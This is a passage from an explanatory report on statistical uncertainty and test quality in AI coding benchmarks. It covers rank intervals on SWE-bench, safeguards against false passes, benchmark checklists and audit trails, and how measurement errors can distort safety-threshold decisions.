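### An interval for a model's rank

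Resampling is the usual way to get an interval for a rank. Software draws problems at random from the benchmark, with some appearing more than once and others not at all. It then recalculates every model's score from its results on those problems and ranks the models. All models are scored on the same draw because an unusually easy one raises every model's score. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of a model's ranks is its 95% rank interval.

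Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, repeatedly drew random sets of problems from SWE-bench Verified and ranked 173 entries on each draw. Two systems shared first place on the full benchmark at 79.2%, but each came first in only about 30% of the draws. Their 80% rank intervals ran from first to sixth, and 13 systems belonged to the leading group. Each draw contained 268 problems instead of 500, because ordinary resampling can fail when models are tied. Smaller draws are noisier, so the intervals may be somewhat too wide for models that really differ.

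The highest score on a leaderboard also tends to be too high, because the winner is likely to have been lucky. Xu and colleagues estimate this excess at 0.9 points for the two leaders. The record rose 13 times in 2025, seven of them by less than 0.9 points.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Have Converged*, reached a similar conclusion with a different method. They compared each system in Verified's top 30 with the one ranked just below it, using the problems that only one of the two solved, and found no significant difference in any of the 29 pairs. The top ten systems all solved the same 285 problems and all failed the same 51, so only the other 164 could distinguish them. Detecting a difference between a typical pair near the top would take about 26,000 similar problems. On the full set of 2,294 SWE-bench tasks, where scores range much more widely, 14 of 23 neighbouring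 pairs differed significantly.

Rank intervals can also be narrow. *TraceDance* (2026) scores nine models on 107 small benchmarks, and Claude Opus 4.8 came first in 99.9% of draws. Resampling the tasks inside each benchmark as well widened the score intervals only slightly.

The same two-level approach can include the choice of tests. After drawing a problem, the software draws from that problem's tests, and a program passes only if it passes every test drawn. This requires the result of each test, not just each program's final verdict. If a model's rank changes a lot between draws, that rank depends heavily on a few tests.

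But resampling tests has two weaknesses. Drawing 20 times with replacement from 20 tests leaves out about a third of them on average, so a program that fails one test passes 36% of the draws. The resampled scores are therefore too high, although their ranking may still be informative. Resampling also can't catch a wrong program that passes all the existing tests, because it passes every draw too, so the interval leaves out the errors that strengthened suites were built to find. Scoring the same programs with a second, independently written suite is a better check.

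### What each safeguard catches

| Safeguard | Errors it can reveal | Errors it can miss | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted bugs | Code that the tests never run or check | Mistakes unlike the planted ones | Computing time |
| Known-wrong programs | A check that accepts obvious or common mistakes | Mistakes that new models make | Collecting and labelling programs |
| Held-out tests | Programs fitted to the visible tests | Gaps that both sets of tests share | Writing tests and keeping them separate |
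| Independent reference solutions | Wrong stored answers, and tests tied to one solution | Misreadings that both programmers share | An engineer's time on each problem |
| Versioned suites with old results re-scored | Score changes caused by new tests | Errors that remain in the latest version | Storing and re-running old programs |
| A second score on an audited subset | The effect of known faulty problems | Faults that the audit missed | Expert review, and fewer problems |

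Running known-wrong programs through a check probably reveals the most about its errors for the least effort. VERT's model checker, described earlier, never reached the comparison it was supposed to make, and a single translation known to be wrong would have exposed this immediately. Hassnain recommends that developers of translators confirm that their verifiers reach the comparison, release exactly the files that passed, and report how they tested the check.

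Writing extra tests has become cheap. SWE-ABS cost about $2.50 per task, or $1,250 for all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, compared with $1.60 per task for UTBoost. These figures don't include the time people spent reading the new tests, which is how they found the 53 tasks whose tests were too specific. Review will probably cost more than writing the tests.

Adding tests also means that old and new scores can't be compared unless somebody re-runs the old programs on the new tests. Yu, Zhu and colleagues could correct two SWE-bench leaderboards because they had the submitted patches. If a leaderboard stored only scores, its maintainers would have to ask every developer to submit again.

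A second score, with faulty problems corrected or removed, shows how much those problems matter. *HLE-Verified* (2026) repaired questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of difficult academic questions, and six models' accuracy on the revised questions rose by 30 to 40 points. But an audited subset can mislead if reviewers audit only the problems that a model often fails, as OpenAI did for SWE-bench Verified. Removing the faulty tasks they find would raise scores, while tasks with weak tests would mostly stay in because models pass them more easily. A random audit would avoid this bias but would find fewer faults for the same effort.

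### Checklists and audit trails

Several groups have turned these safeguards into checklists. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Agentic Benchmark Checklist. It covers whether a task requires the ability being measured, whether a passing result means success, and whether the developers report the benchmark's limitations. Its recommendations for code are to have people verify the tests, measure the tests' quality, and choose inputs that affect the output. Random negative numbers, for instance, are a poor test of a function that returns zero for every negative input.

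Zhu and colleagues applied the checklist to ten popular benchmarks and found flaws in how seven of them evaluated success. KernelBench, which tests code for graphics processors, overstated the share of correct programs by 31 percentage points because its random tests left out important kinds of input.

*Code Benchmarks Should Prioritize Rigor, Reliability, and Reproducibility* (Cao, Chan and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 672 code benchmarks and found that 85% had no measures to ensure reliable judgements, such as a check that the tests had high coverage. The paper also provides a 55-item checklist.

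Checklists are better at revealing omissions than at measuring quality. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) applied the Agentic Benchmark Checklist to its own benchmark and reported that the benchmark lacked a comparison with human researchers. But HumanEval could have met a checklist's requirement for high coverage, since its tests ran nearly every branch of the reference solutions, even though they accepted half of GPT-4's wrong programs. *BetterBench* (2024) asks developers to acknowledge that its checklist is only a minimum.

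In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) calls for evidence that readers can check and proposes the rule "no leaderboard without an audit trail". The trail would state how people reviewed the benchmark, what they removed, which unstated details the tests require, what the developers did about leaked solutions, and how much uncertainty remains. It would also give a second score for any cleaner part of the benchmark.

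Ganhotra points out that OpenAI published its conclusions about SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro but not its labels for each task. Without those labels, nobody else can recalculate scores on the sound tasks or challenge individual judgements. Company benchmarks are even harder to check. For example, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 scored 73.1% on its internal benchmark, Expert-SWE, but did not disclose what the benchmark contained or how it was vetted.

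Ganhotra's case is strong because most of the corrections described above would be impossible without such records. Liu, Liu and colleagues could compare systems problem by problem only because SWE-bench publishes individual results. Even there, 54% of the submissions to Verified didn't identify a single model in a usable form. The main drawback of making records public is that detailed labels and repaired tests could end up in training data. Developers could reduce this risk by giving outside auditors the full records and publishing only part of them.

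For the model in the worked example, a useful report might read: "The model scored 70% on 500 problems with version 2 of the tests. Corrected for test errors, its score is 67% (95% interval 59–75%), based on 200 labelled programs." It could also add the rank interval and the score on the audited tasks.

### When safety decisions rely on coding scores

Coding scores can affect safety decisions as well as purchases and publicity. OpenAI says it uses measurements of its models' capabilities in decisions under its Preparedness Framework, its policy for managing severe risks from advanced models. It warns that flawed evaluations can misrepresent safety cases, the arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

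False passes overstate what a model can do, and false failures understate it. Which error is worse depends on what the score is used to argue.

Suppose a company requires extra security once a model can solve 75% of a set of hacking tasks. A model truly solves 80%, but the tests reject 15% of its correct solutions and accept 5% of its wrong ones. Its measured score is 69%, so the company wrongly concludes that the extra security isn't needed. False passes raise the score and could lead to unnecessary restrictions. Zhu and colleagues report that applying their checklist to CVE-Bench, a cybersecurity benchmark, reduced its overstatement of agents' performance by 33 points.

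If the company instead uses a score to argue that a model is reliable enough to repair critical software without human review, false passes are more dangerous than false failures, because they hide bugs that will reach users. False failures only delay a useful system.

The confidence limit used should also match the argument. In the worked example, the corrected score is 67%, with an interval from 59% to 75%. That interval is too wide to show that the model can solve at most 70% of the problems, because the upper limit is 75%, or that it solves at least 65%, because the lower limit is 59%.

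False failures matter especially for the strongest models, because these models write few wrong programs that the tests could accept. Adding tests to catch more wrong programs would barely correct their scores, and any faulty new tests would lower those scores further.
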